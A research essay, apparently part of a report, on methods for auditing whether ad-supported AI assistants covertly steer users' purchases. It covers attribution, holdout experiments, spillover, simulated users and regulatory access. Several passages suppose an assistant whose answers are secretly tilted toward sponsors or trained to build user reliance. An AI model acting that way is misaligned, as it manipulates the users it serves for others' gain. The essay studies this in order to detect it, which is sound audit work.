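Attribution, which credits an ad with the sales that follow it, dispenses with a comparison group altogether. TikTok has measured the resulting error in its own advertising for new users. In several countries, the number of new users credited to paid ads was consistently higher than the number that experiments showed the ads had gained, as Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*. They define

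share that would have come anyway = 1 − (lift ÷ attributed conversions),

where lift is the number of extra users. In Google's retargeting experiment, this share was nearly nine in ten.

The share can also be negative, since attribution misses some sales that an ad caused. This could matter a lot for assistants. Someone who reads a mattress recommendation in ChatGPT and buys the mattress in a shop leaves no click, so attribution may miss that sale while crediting the assistant with others it didn't cause.

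A figure for ChatGPT's ads shows how little attribution can establish. In October 2026 the measurement company DoubleVerify announced that Weight Watchers' cost per new customer from these ads was 15.3% below the company's benchmark. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, the announcement omitted Weight Watchers' spending, the dates the ads ran and the number of customers they brought in.

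Nobody can rule out chance without knowing how many customers were attributed to the campaign. A cost per customer 15.3% below the benchmark means about 18% more customers for the same money. If customers arrive independently and the benchmark is exact, chance alone could explain that difference for any campaign with fewer than about 140 attributed customers.

Even with thousands of customers, the cost per attributed customer wouldn't show that the ads were a bargain, because some of those customers would have joined anyway. Suppose the benchmark is $100 per attributed customer and 60% of those customers joined only because of the ads. Each extra customer then costs $167. ChatGPT's ads cost $84.70 per attributed customer, but if only 40% of those customers are extra, because many had asked about Weight Watchers before seeing the ad, each extra customer costs $212, more than the benchmark's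 $167.

Such errors may become more common as OpenAI counts more kinds of sale. Since August 2026, its reports to advertisers have included purchases by people who only saw an ad within the previous day. Rijo notes that OpenAI doesn't use these purchases to set prices or choose audiences. If a user asks for the best price on a particular mattress, sees an ad for it and orders it that evening, the purchase would count.

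### Misleading comparisons between users of an assistant

Comparing ChatGPT's free users with Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no ads, can get even the direction of the ads' effect wrong. Suppose that without any ads, 2.0% of free users and 2.3% of subscribers would buy a certain mattress, and that the ads raise the free users' rate to 2.1%. Free users' rate is still 0.2 percentage points below subscribers', so the ads appear to reduce purchases. With a million people in each group, that difference is about ten standard errors from zero, so neither the study's size nor its statistical significance would reveal the error.

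Comparing the same people before and after they switch plans can still mislead, because whatever prompted the switch may also change what they buy. For example, someone may subscribe while furnishing a new house and buy more of everything that month.

Free users who turn off ads are a poor comparison group too. If they buy less, it could be because they don't see ads, because they are warier shoppers, or because their lower message limit makes them ask the assistant fewer questions. A company can separate the effect of ads from the other two by hiding ads from a random group of free users without changing their message limits.

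Online shops can also compare visitors who arrive from a chatbot with those from other sources. Kaiser and Schulze did this for 973 websites between August 2024 and July 2025, using over 50,000 purchases by visitors from ChatGPT and 164 million by others. ChatGPT's links were all unpaid at the time. After adjusting for website, device and month, they found that visitors from ordinary search results had 13% higher odds of buying than visitors from ChatGPT, and visitors from paid social media posts had 53% lower odds.

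Smaller industry reports disagree. One found that 15.9% of visitors from chatbots bought something, compared with 1.8% from search, while another found that chatbot visitors were 9% less likely to buy than visitors from other sources. The reports covered different shops, but even if they agreed, they would show only who clicks on a chatbot's links. A person who has compared five espresso machines in ChatGPT and clicks through to one of them is nearly ready to buy, and might have bought the same machine after an hour of searching. Kaiser and Schulze call their study descriptive and don't claim that ChatGPT caused the purchases.

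Comparisons over time can also mislead, because assistants and their users both keep changing. Kaiser and Schulze found that ChatGPT's visitors became more likely to buy during the year but spent less per order, which they attribute to people getting better at using the assistant. Researchers who compare behavior before and after a new commercial feature could easily mistake such a trend for the feature's effect. Seasonal changes in shopping can cause the same mistake. Yesilyurt counted product cards in ChatGPT's answers and found them spreading between mid-October and Black Friday, when people start buying more anyway.

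Random assignment removes these problems only if updates reach both groups together. Suppose a company improves its model halfway through a study, but only in the commercial version. Users in that group may then buy more because the advice is better, which would look like commercial influence. If the company updates both versions on the same day, the comparison remains fair, but the result is an average over two models and may not describe either. The simplest precaution is to freeze both versions during the study. Where that isn't possible, the company should record which model wrote each answer and report the results for each model separately.

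### Why simulated shoppers don't solve the problem

Since real studies need so many people, researchers may be tempted to simulate the shoppers with language models. A million simulated conversations would cost far less than real ones, and researchers could show the same simulated person both versions of the assistant, which is impossible with a human.

But the simulated person may change from one conversation to another. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of a person's traits open, and the model fills them in from the conversation. For example, the model may play a serious athlete if a health coach talks about training in technical terms, but someone less active if the coach talks about exercise more generally, so a researcher comparing the two coaches would be comparing them on different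 kinds of client.

In general, the average response to a version of the assistant is

sum over all kinds of people of (share of that kind × their response to the version).

A randomized experiment gives both groups the same mix of shoppers apart from chance, but when a language model simulates the shoppers, the mix can depend on which version of the assistant it talks to. For example, if the commercial version talks about luxury mattresses, the model might play a wealthy shopper in 60% of conversations with it but in only 40% of conversations with the neutral version. If wealthy shoppers choose the expensive mattress 50% of the time and others 10% of the time, whichever version they talk to, the simulation would show 34% choosing it with the commercial version and 26% with the neutral one. That is an apparent effect of 8 percentage points, even though the version doesn't change either type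 of shopper's choices. Running more simulations would not remove this error and would make the false effect look more certain.

Lin and colleagues detect the problem by asking simulated users about traits that a conversation couldn't change in a real person, such as race. If the answers differ between the two versions by more than chance would produce, the simulated populations have drifted apart. The researchers found this drift in several major model families.

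They could reduce the bias by having the model specify more of the simulated user's traits in advance. After a trial run, they ask the simulated user about a missing trait, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to the description used with both versions. This helped substantially when the trait was closely related to the experiment, as wealth would be in a study of mattress purchases. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse, so a researcher has to guess correctly which traits matter.

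Fixing the drift would not make the simulated shoppers respond as people do. The models that Shen and colleagues tested misjudged how far people's opinions had moved. Simulated shoppers are more useful for rehearsing an audit, for example to check that the program flags the right conversations before real users take part.

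## Can slow or spreading influence be detected?

Experiments can detect slow influence if researchers keep the groups separate for long enough, possibly a year or more. Influence that spreads from one user to another is harder to detect because it also reaches the holdout group, so it doesn't show up as a difference between the groups.

Few online experiments last long enough to track slow influence. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically ran for between three days and three months, although the companies cared most about results over quarters or years.

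### Four patterns over time

Suppose the commercial version of an assistant raises sales of a sponsored product by 20% in its first month. Four patterns could produce that result, and they have different consequences for users.

| Pattern | What happens after the first month | Design that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases brought forward | The commercial group buys less than the holdout, until total purchases are equal | Follow both groups well past the end of the commercial answers |
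| Fading | The difference in purchases shrinks toward zero, but the extra sales remain | A long holdout, with follow-up after the commercial answers stop |
| Accumulation | The difference keeps growing | A long holdout in which people enter at different times |
| Changed trust or reliance | Users respond differently to the same advice | Switch some users to the other version after a period |

Staggered entry helps researchers separate the effect of longer exposure from seasonal changes, which could also make a difference grow over time. If some users get the commercial version in January, others in April and others in July, researchers can compare people with seven, four and one months of exposure on the same day in July.

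Switching users between conditions separates the effect of today's answer from the effect of earlier ones. In a hypothetical experiment on a sponsored brand of coffee, which people buy often, researchers randomly assign users to four sequences of conditions and count purchases in the fourth month. The figures are invented.

| First three months | Fourth month | Bought the sponsored coffee in the fourth month |
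|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 2.0% |
| Neutral | Commercial | 2.6% |
| Commercial | Neutral | 2.2% |
| Commercial | Commercial | 3.0% |

Commercial answers raise purchases by 0.6 percentage points among people who have never received them before. Three earlier months of commercial answers add 0.2 points if the current answers are neutral and 0.4 points if they are commercial. Earlier exposure therefore makes users more responsive to commercial answers, and a one-month experiment would measure only 0.6 points of the 1.0-point effect reached after that exposure.

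Google has used both comparisons to study how people learn to ignore or notice search ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes showing two groups different ads for months and then showing both the same ads. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they saw earlier. Because this method gives no result until the end, Google also shows the changed ads to a new random sample of users each day, for that day only. Comparing these users with people who have had the changed ads for months reveals the learning as it happens.

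People who switch from commercial to neutral answers may then buy less coffee because their cupboards are full or because they no longer trust the assistant. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the assistant recommend something the users haven't bought, such as a kettle, and comparing how many people in each group follow the advice.

### What remained after 432 ad campaigns

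The largest collection of evidence on what happens after ads stop comes from Google's display network. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) analyzed 432 experiments in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*. The experiments averaged 20 days and 4 million users, and most used predicted ghost ads. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17% and conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, by 8%.

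They then measured carryover, which is the ads' effect after the campaign relative to their effect during it:

carryover = (total extra visits by the end of follow-up ÷ extra visits during the campaign) − 1.

Average carryover was 16.4%, meaning that a campaign that caused 1,000 extra visits while it ran would have caused 1,164 in total four weeks later. The median was only 2.9%. For the number of visitors rather than visits, the average was 6.2% and the median was zero. A typical campaign therefore had little further effect after it ended, but the holdout group didn't catch up either, as it would have if the ads had only brought visits forward.

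At the 10th percentile of campaigns, the treated group lost 47% of its extra visits within four weeks, while at the 90th percentile the gain nearly doubled. Johnson and colleagues classify carryover in visits as positive for 58% of campaigns, negative for 32% and neither for 10%. Negative carryover suggests that the ads made people visit sooner rather than more often.

These percentages are less reliable than the averages. The researchers, who call this analysis preliminary, fitted a straight line to each campaign's running total of extra visits. A running total carries each day's chance fluctuation into every later day, so it can drift steadily up or down even if the ads have no lasting effect. This drift would often appear as a statistically significant trend in a test that treats each day's running total as independent.

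The carryover estimates also cover only 89 campaigns, because the researchers needed four weeks of data after the campaign and a reasonably clear effect during it. Some users deleted their cookies in that time, which hides part of any lasting effect. The analysis counted visits rather than purchases, which were too noisy to follow this way.

The effects of recommendations can also fade quickly. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that personalized podcast recommendations on Spotify had large effects during an experiment, but these effects shrank soon after it ended, and some disappeared.

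### When a response takes a year

People can also take many months to respond fully to a change. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment on almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora. Pandora randomly assigned them to one of nine levels of audio advertising or to the usual service. The group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

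By the last month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a month-long experiment would have found less than a third of it.

Google's researchers found that exponential curves describe this kind of learning reasonably well. If half of the eventual effect appears after h months, then

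share of the eventual effect visible after t months = 1 − 2<sup>−t/h</sup>.

If an effect takes two months to reach half its eventual size (h = 2), an experiment would detect 29% of it after one month and 98% after a year, which roughly matches Pandora's results. Sigerson and colleagues report that changes to what people see on social media can take about a month to reach half their eventual effect on the number of daily users.

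Different outcomes can take different amounts of time to stabilize, even on one service. In a second Pandora experiment, with over seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that listening took more than a year to stabilize, while paid subscriptions took less than six months. Auditors of an assistant therefore shouldn't assume that users' beliefs have stabilized because their purchases have.

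Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years after finding that heavy advertising made people less willing to click. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove this change in willingness. But users could see these ads and learn to avoid them. Covert influence might not provoke the same reaction, because users who don't know that bad advice was sponsored can't learn to avoid sponsored advice.

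### A month with a relationship-seeking assistant

The best experimental evidence on slow changes in how people relate to an assistant comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

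The researchers varied how much relationship-seeking behavior the model showed, such as joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user's life. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations at an adjustable strength, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet over the month, the warmer versions made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 2.7 points more reliant on the model. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the model, acting on its advice or using its information. People didn't find the warmer versions any more helpful.

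An assistant's covert influence over users could grow even if they don't think its advice has improved. A commercial version trained to bring people back might first make them rely on it and later affect their purchases. An experiment limited to the first sponsored answer would miss this later effect.

After a month, people in the daily study who had used the warmer versions were also 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the daily or single-conversation study, so comparing the two studies is only suggestive. Comparisons among versions within each study are much stronger evidence.

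They also report that 23% of daily users came to want the model more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency. That share isn't alarming by itself, because about a quarter of people might fall into this category if their ratings only fluctuated at random. Wanting and liking can each rise or fall, which gives four combinations. The better evidence is that about one more person in every 23 fell into the category with relationship-seeking versions of the model than with cold versions.

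The experiment involved no products or sponsors, and its effect on reliance was small. It also fixed how often people talked to the model, so it couldn't show whether they would have chosen to use the warmer versions more. Gausen argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that influence accumulates with repeated exposure. A month of general conversation supports the case for longer experiments but doesn't show that commercial influence accumulates in the same way.

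### Facebook's users without ads

Facebook has kept a far longer holdout. Since 2013 it has randomly assigned about 0.5% of its users, when they join, to see no ads in their main feed. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some in this holdout and some ordinary users.

The researchers measured how much people with and without ads valued Facebook by offering each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to stop using it for a month. They told participants that some of the offers would be real. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate the payment that half of each group would accept. The estimate was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

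The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18 a month, about 10% of the value people placed on Facebook. $3.18 also happened to be Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide, so the study could have missed a loss to users nearly as large as Facebook's revenue from them, although revenue per user was higher in the United States and Europe. Comparing medians could also miss a large loss concentrated in a small minority.

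None of this reveals much about belief or purchases. Someone who bought a worse mattress because of an ad may value Facebook as much as before, especially if they never learn it was worse. In a presentation of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis notes that a full analysis would also need to include purchases made after clicking an ad. Researchers could use the holdout for such a study if they linked it to purchase records or asked its members factual questions about products.

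Ads did affect behavior on Facebook, where people who saw them spent 9.4% less time than people who didn't. In a separate experiment with 1,810 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide 82% of Facebook's ads, which increased time on the platform by 6%. But time is an ambiguous measure of harm, since an ad may shorten a visit by sending someone to a product they want.

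### Can early results predict later ones?

Waiting a year is expensive, so companies often predict the long-run effect from early measures such as clicks and first-week purchases. The simplest prediction is that the early effect will continue. This often works well enough for business decisions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time (cited in Sigerson et al.).

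However, two months may be too short to reveal slow influence, and two results that lead to the same decision can differ greatly in size. Reversals are also more common in some of the cases that matter here. Facebook once removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. The workshop's experts also mentioned games in which aggressive selling raised revenue at first but later lowered it because players left.

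A more elaborate method, called a surrogate index, uses past data to predict each person's long-run outcome from several early measures. Researchers then compare the average prediction in the two groups:

estimated long-run effect = average prediction in the commercial group − average prediction in the holdout.

Besides random assignment, the method requires two assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. Surrogacy means that among people with the same early measures and background, knowing which version they had would not help predict their later purchases. Comparability means that early measures predict later purchases in the experiment just as they did in the past data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) illustrates surrogacy with price discounts, which must affect whether customers stay only through things the company has already observed, such as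 what customers read or watch and how much they spend.

The surrogacy assumption fails when influence brings purchases forward. Suppose that in past data, people who bought a mattress in January didn't buy another that year, while 5% of those who didn't buy in January bought one later. A commercial assistant then persuades 100 people who would have bought in June to buy in January instead. The estimate from the surrogate index is 100 × (1 − 0.05) = 95 extra sales for the year, but the true number is zero.

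The index can just as easily miss a real effect. If the assistant convinces people that only foam mattresses are good for back pain, they may not buy one until their old mattress wears out. Their early purchases would match those of the holdout group, so the index would predict no effect.

Even early measures that capture everything the assistant does can mislead. People who like a service tend to click more and stay longer, but clickbait can raise clicks while driving people away. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this reversal the surrogate paradox. A milder version appeared in Google's display experiments, where a 10% lift in site visits went with only a 5.1% lift in conversions because the extra visitors were less ready to buy than the usual ones.

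A permanent commercial version adds another difficulty because it keeps influencing people after the early measurements. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found evidence against both assumptions in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, they propose learning from past experiments instead of past users. Their method finds past experiments whose effects developed like the new one's over the first 20 days, then uses their later results to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55.

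This avoids assuming that a person's early and late purchases are related in the same way in both groups. But it requires a large collection of long experiments, and 55 days is still short for a product bought as rarely as a mattress. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that predictions of late effects from early ones can be biased when the effects are small. If one group happens to contain more heavy shoppers, it will buy more in both periods, which makes a chance difference look like a lasting effect.

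An auditor could use early measures to decide which experiments to run for longer. But these measures can't establish that an assistant has no slow influence until someone has checked them against long experiments on assistants. The workshop's experts likewise concluded that there was "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment."

### When people leave

The longer an experiment lasts, the more people leave, and the commercial version may drive some of them away. Suppose each group has 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 are skeptics who never buy sponsored products. The other 80,000 buy at a rate of 2.5%, so each group makes 2,000 purchases, a rate of 2.0% across all users. If the commercial version has no effect on purchases but causes half the skeptics to leave, the rate among its remaining users is 2,000 ÷ 90,000, or 2.2%, and it would appear to raise the purchase rate by about 11%.

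An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this error because it includes people who left. Pandora could make one because it could count anyone who stopped listening as having zero hours. By the end of the experiment, the group that heard the most ads had 2% fewer weekly listeners than the group that heard the usual number. People who listened less often or not at all accounted for about four fifths of the fall in hours, so comparing only the remaining listeners would have missed much of the effect.

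Purchases are harder to measure, because people who stop using an assistant still buy things elsewhere, and the assistant's records don't include those purchases. An auditor would need records from stores or payment companies, or permission to contact people later. With only the assistant's records, the experiment measures purchases made through the assistant, and a fall could mean that people now shop elsewhere.

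Surveys add another chance for people to drop out. In the Facebook study, 3.1% of people without ads who saw the invitation completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of people with ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for differences in who responded, and checked whether ads had driven users away. The typical person in each group had been on Facebook for over 11 years, and the groups differed by 11 days. This suggests that ads didn't drive many people off Facebook, but the survey may still have attracted people with different opinions in the two groups. Kirk and colleagues had much less missing data, since 89% of daily users and 87% of single-conversation users completed the study.

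### Influence that reaches the holdout

All these designs assume that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else. But a user who gets a commercial answer may tell a friend in the holdout which mattress to buy. To see what this does to an experiment, suppose that

chance of buying = b + d × (1 if the person has the commercial version, otherwise 0) + s × q,

where b is the rate without any commercial influence, d is the direct effect, q is the share of all users with the commercial version, and s is the spillover when everyone has it. The spillover s × q is the same in both groups, so comparing them measures only d. The effect of giving everyone the commercial version is d + s.

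For example, let b be 2.0%, d 0.6 points and s 0.4 points, with 90% of users on the commercial version. The commercial group buys at 2.96% and the holdout at 2.36%. Comparing the two groups correctly gives the direct effect of 0.6 points but misses the other 0.4. A larger sample or a longer experiment of the same kind would not reveal the missing 0.4 points.

Advice can also spread through reviews and sales rankings. If the commercial version sells more of one mattress, buyers write more reviews of it and shops rank it higher. The neutral version then finds those reviews and rankings when it searches, and may recommend the same mattress. Its answers would no longer show what the assistant would have recommended without commercial influence.

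Many people use several assistants, so someone in ChatGPT's holdout might still get sponsored advice from another company's assistant. The experiment would then measure only what ChatGPT's commercial version adds to that influence. If both assistants promote the same brand, the added effect could be small even though their combined effect is large. A single company can't create a holdout free of all commercial assistants, but it can ask people beforehand which others they use and break down the results by their answers.

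Price changes also affect everyone. A sponsor with more customers might raise its price, or a rival might cut its own to compete. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their study of what happens when one person stops seeing ads doesn't show what would happen if everyone did, because products and prices would then change. One of them, Nils Wernerfelt, says there is growing evidence that firms close and prices rise when digital ads become less effective, as Pavlus reports in *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?*. Market-wide effects can therefore help consumers as well as harm them, and a user-level holdout would miss both.

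### Randomizing households or regions

Researchers can capture some spillover by assigning whole households or regions to one version. Assigning households captures advice between partners, and assigning regions also captures advice between neighbors and local price changes. A better design randomly varies the share of commercial users across regions, then randomly selects which users in each region get the commercial version. If holdout members buy the sponsored mattress more often where 90% of other users have the commercial version than where 10% do, the difference measures spillover.

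The cost is precision, because people in the same household or region tend to buy alike. The number of users needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of users in each household or region and ρ measures how similar their purchases are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With two users per household and ρ = 0.3, a study needs 30% more people. With 10,000 users per region and ρ of only 0.001, it needs about 11 times as many.

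Adding more users to each region soon stops helping. With ρ = 0.001, a region provides no more information than 1,000 unrelated people, however many users it has. A purchase study that needs 315,000 unrelated people per group would therefore need at least 315 regions per group, more than the 210 television market areas in the United States. Even after adjusting for earlier sales, a regional study will usually detect only fairly large effects.

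Some spillover also crosses regions, because online reviews reach the whole country and many sellers charge one national price. Researchers could instead compare countries where commercial assistants launch at different times, but companies often choose markets that are large or growing. A rise in sponsored sales after a launch might then reflect the growth that attracted the company.

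## Who could run such an audit?

Only an AI company could run the whole audit, but it has little reason to publish a bad result.

| | Randomize users | See both versions of an answer | Link answers to purchases or surveys | Publish an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Yes | Yes, if it builds a neutral version | Surveys, and purchases that advertisers report to it | Could, but has little reason to |
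| Advertiser | Only regions, and only for its own ads | No | Its own sales | Could, but has little reason to |
| Measurement firm | Only within a client's campaign | No | Clients' sales | Usually needs the client's permission |
| Academics | Only volunteers | No, only an imitation of the neutral version | Yes, with volunteers' permission | Yes |
| Regulator | Rarely | Can demand what the company has stored | Can demand records | Yes, except for confidential business information |

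Morosini and colleagues note that, among audits with real users, experiments run by platforms offer the strongest causal evidence. But these experiments are rare because they happen only when a platform chooses to run them.

### What ChatGPT's advertisers can measure

Advertisers can count the sales that follow their ads in ChatGPT. Rijo reports that OpenAI introduced two tools for this in May 2026. One is a pixel, a piece of code on the seller's website that records what visitors do there, and the other is a direct feed from the seller's own systems. Advertisers can also ask OpenAI's system to aim their ads at people likely to buy. In one version of this option, they still pay for clicks rather than sales, according to OpenAI's guide.

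OpenAI says it gives advertisers totals but no access to individual chats. Its software writes the search queries that match ads to conversations. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, advertisers can't see these queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts.

The new tools for measuring ChatGPT ads offer attribution but no evidence of what the ads caused. Some advertisers nevertheless said in June that the measurement gap had closed, and one agency told AdNews that it could now make "a real performance case" for the ads (*Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap*, 2026). *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported ten outside attribution firms by October.

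OpenAI's guide lists no lift test that withholds ads from a random group of users. Regional tests became possible on May 22, when OpenAI began letting advertisers target states, television markets and ZIP codes, according to BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue*. OpenAI is now exploring such tests with three measurement firms. One of them, WorkMagic, reported a statistically significant lift for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. This is some evidence that the ads caused sales, but statistical significance alone doesn't show how large the lift was.

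Some regional tests are not randomized. BlueAlpha, which sells these tests, suggests ranking regions by past sales and running the ads in the top 50% to 60%. A statistical model then uses 8 to 15 weeks of earlier data to predict what those regions would have sold without ads. If large states were already growing faster than small ones, the model might not fully correct for the difference. Pairing similar states and randomly choosing one in each pair to get the ads would be safer.

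Other outside firms check where ads appear. Integral Ad Science is testing reports on whether ChatGPT ads run beside unsuitable conversations, but only for selected advertisers and with no date for wider access, according to *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026). These reports protect an advertiser's reputation but don't measure whether ChatGPT's answers favor anyone.

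### What an advertiser's test would miss

An advertiser wants to know whether its ads earned more than they cost. Suppose an assistant's answers favor one mattress seller throughout the country, and the seller also runs labeled ads in half the states. Then

purchase rate in states with ads = b + t + a,

purchase rate in states without ads = b + t,

where b is the rate with neutral answers and no ads, t is the effect of the tilted answers, and a is the effect of the ads. The lift test measures the difference, a. If t is 0.5 percentage points and a is 0.1, the seller correctly concludes that its ads raised purchases by 0.1 points, but the test misses an effect five times as large.

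A tilt could also benefit the platform rather than any advertiser. An assistant might encourage people to buy inside the chat, where the platform earns a commission, or to upgrade to a paid plan. Users in both halves of the country would get the same encouragement, so advertisers' tests, which compare the two halves, would not detect it. Advertisers would also have little reason to pay for a test that could.

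Advertisers do care about how often the assistant recommends them. Hila Gil-Dotan, the marketing chief of a company that runs financial comparison sites, says the advertiser appears in ChatGPT's own answer only about 5% of the time, but that a mention there usually shapes the decision. "Nobody reports on that part yet," she told Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*. Even if OpenAI reported these mentions, advertisers still wouldn't know how often a neutral version of ChatGPT would have recommended them.

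### What outsiders can do without permission

Researchers can run experiments on volunteers without an AI company's help. Morosini and colleagues note that some have already studied online platforms by intervening in volunteers' web browsers. Researchers could run a lift test on all of ChatGPT's labeled ads together by using a browser extension to hide them from a random half of a panel, then comparing what the two halves bought.

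To study the answers themselves, the extension would have to change them:

1. A computer randomly assigns each volunteer to one of two groups.
2. When a volunteer asks a shopping question, the extension holds back the reply and sends it to a separate language model.
3. For one group, that model writes a neutral version that describes several suitable products evenly. For the other, it rewords the reply but keeps every recommendation and its emphasis.
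4. The researchers later survey both groups and collect their receipts.

Both groups get a rewritten answer so that the delay or the second model's style can't explain a difference between them.

This design's weakness is that the second model doesn't know what ChatGPT would have recommended without commercial influence. If ChatGPT honestly recommends the best mattress, rewriting its answer to be even-handed will still reduce that mattress's sales. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a recommendation, whether or not anyone paid for it.

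A better design would have ChatGPT write both answers. The extension could add a request to a random half of the questions asking ChatGPT to disregard any sponsor, and add an irrelevant request of the same length to the rest. A request to disregard sponsors nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in the flight-booking tests by Maier and colleagues. If it changed ChatGPT's recommendations, researchers would have a reason to suspect a hidden instruction. If it changed nothing, they still couldn't rule out influence from training or from paid rankings in the search results.

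Researchers could instead build their own chat interface and connect it to a company's model. They could control every instruction and store two drafts of every answer, as in the paired-answer design. But this setup would lack the company's ads, product cards and hidden instructions, as well as the user's saved memories, so like the book experiment, it wouldn't test the company's own product.

Panels are also small. With 5,000 volunteers per group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in purchases from 2.0% to about 2.9%, or a change of about 3 percentage points in a belief that half of people hold. Recruiting people who are about to buy a mattress helps a lot. If 20% of them would choose a certain brand without any influence, 1,000 people per group are enough to detect a rise to about 25%.

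Volunteers may not behave like other users because they know they are in a study, and people willing to install such an extension may be unusually wary of advertising. A desktop browser extension also misses conversations in the phone app. Accounts operated by language models, like those that Morosini and colleagues created on X, remove the need to recruit people, but they can't be used to measure changes in people's beliefs or purchases.

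A company can also shut such a study down. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit automatically extracting the assistant's output, which may cover an extension even if the volunteer agrees to it. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political ads from volunteers. The US court decision in *Sandvig v. Barr* was about criminal liability under a computer-hacking law, so a company can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. Morosini and colleagues read the decision too broadly when they cite it as allowing researchers to violate a platform's terms.

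Privacy is harder to protect here than in studies of public posts, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and relatives, and an extension that can read shopping questions can read the rest too. The software should pick out shopping questions on the volunteer's own computer and send the researchers only the product names, the volunteer's group and the survey answers. This makes errors harder to investigate, since nobody can go back to the full conversation.

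### What the law can compel

Regulators can obtain far more than volunteers can provide, but most of their powers cover records rather than experiments.

| Who and under which law | What they can demand | Could they compel an experiment on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved researchers, EU Digital Services Act | Internal data relevant to certain risks | No |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Data, explanations of algorithms, inspections | No express power |
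| EU authorities, AI Act | Documents, and in some cases access to test the model | No express power |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents, testimony, special reports | Not while investigating, but an order after a violation can require testing |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority, consumer law | Documents and information | No express power |
| The same UK authority, digital markets law | Information, including the results of tests it specifies | Yes, for firms it has designated |

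The Digital Services Act now applies to ChatGPT, at least in part. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, and the extra duties apply by January 2027, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits, share data with researchers and publish an archive of its ads.

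It is less clear whether these duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users there. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, mattress advice that ChatGPT writes without searching could fall outside the rules.

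Researchers can ask the company directly for publicly accessible data or apply for approval to study its internal data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Public data will be of limited use here because conversations with an assistant are private. The ad archive will help researchers identify advertisers, but not unpaid recommendations or purchases.

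Internal data could be much more useful. Approved researchers have been able to request it since October 29, 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). They must be studying a "systemic risk," which under the Digital Services Act includes risks to consumer protection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure, and its preamble lists A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request. Researchers could therefore ask OpenAI for the results if it had already compared a commercial version with a neutral one, but they couldn't make it run the comparison. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) also warns that significant legal, technical and organizational barriers remain.

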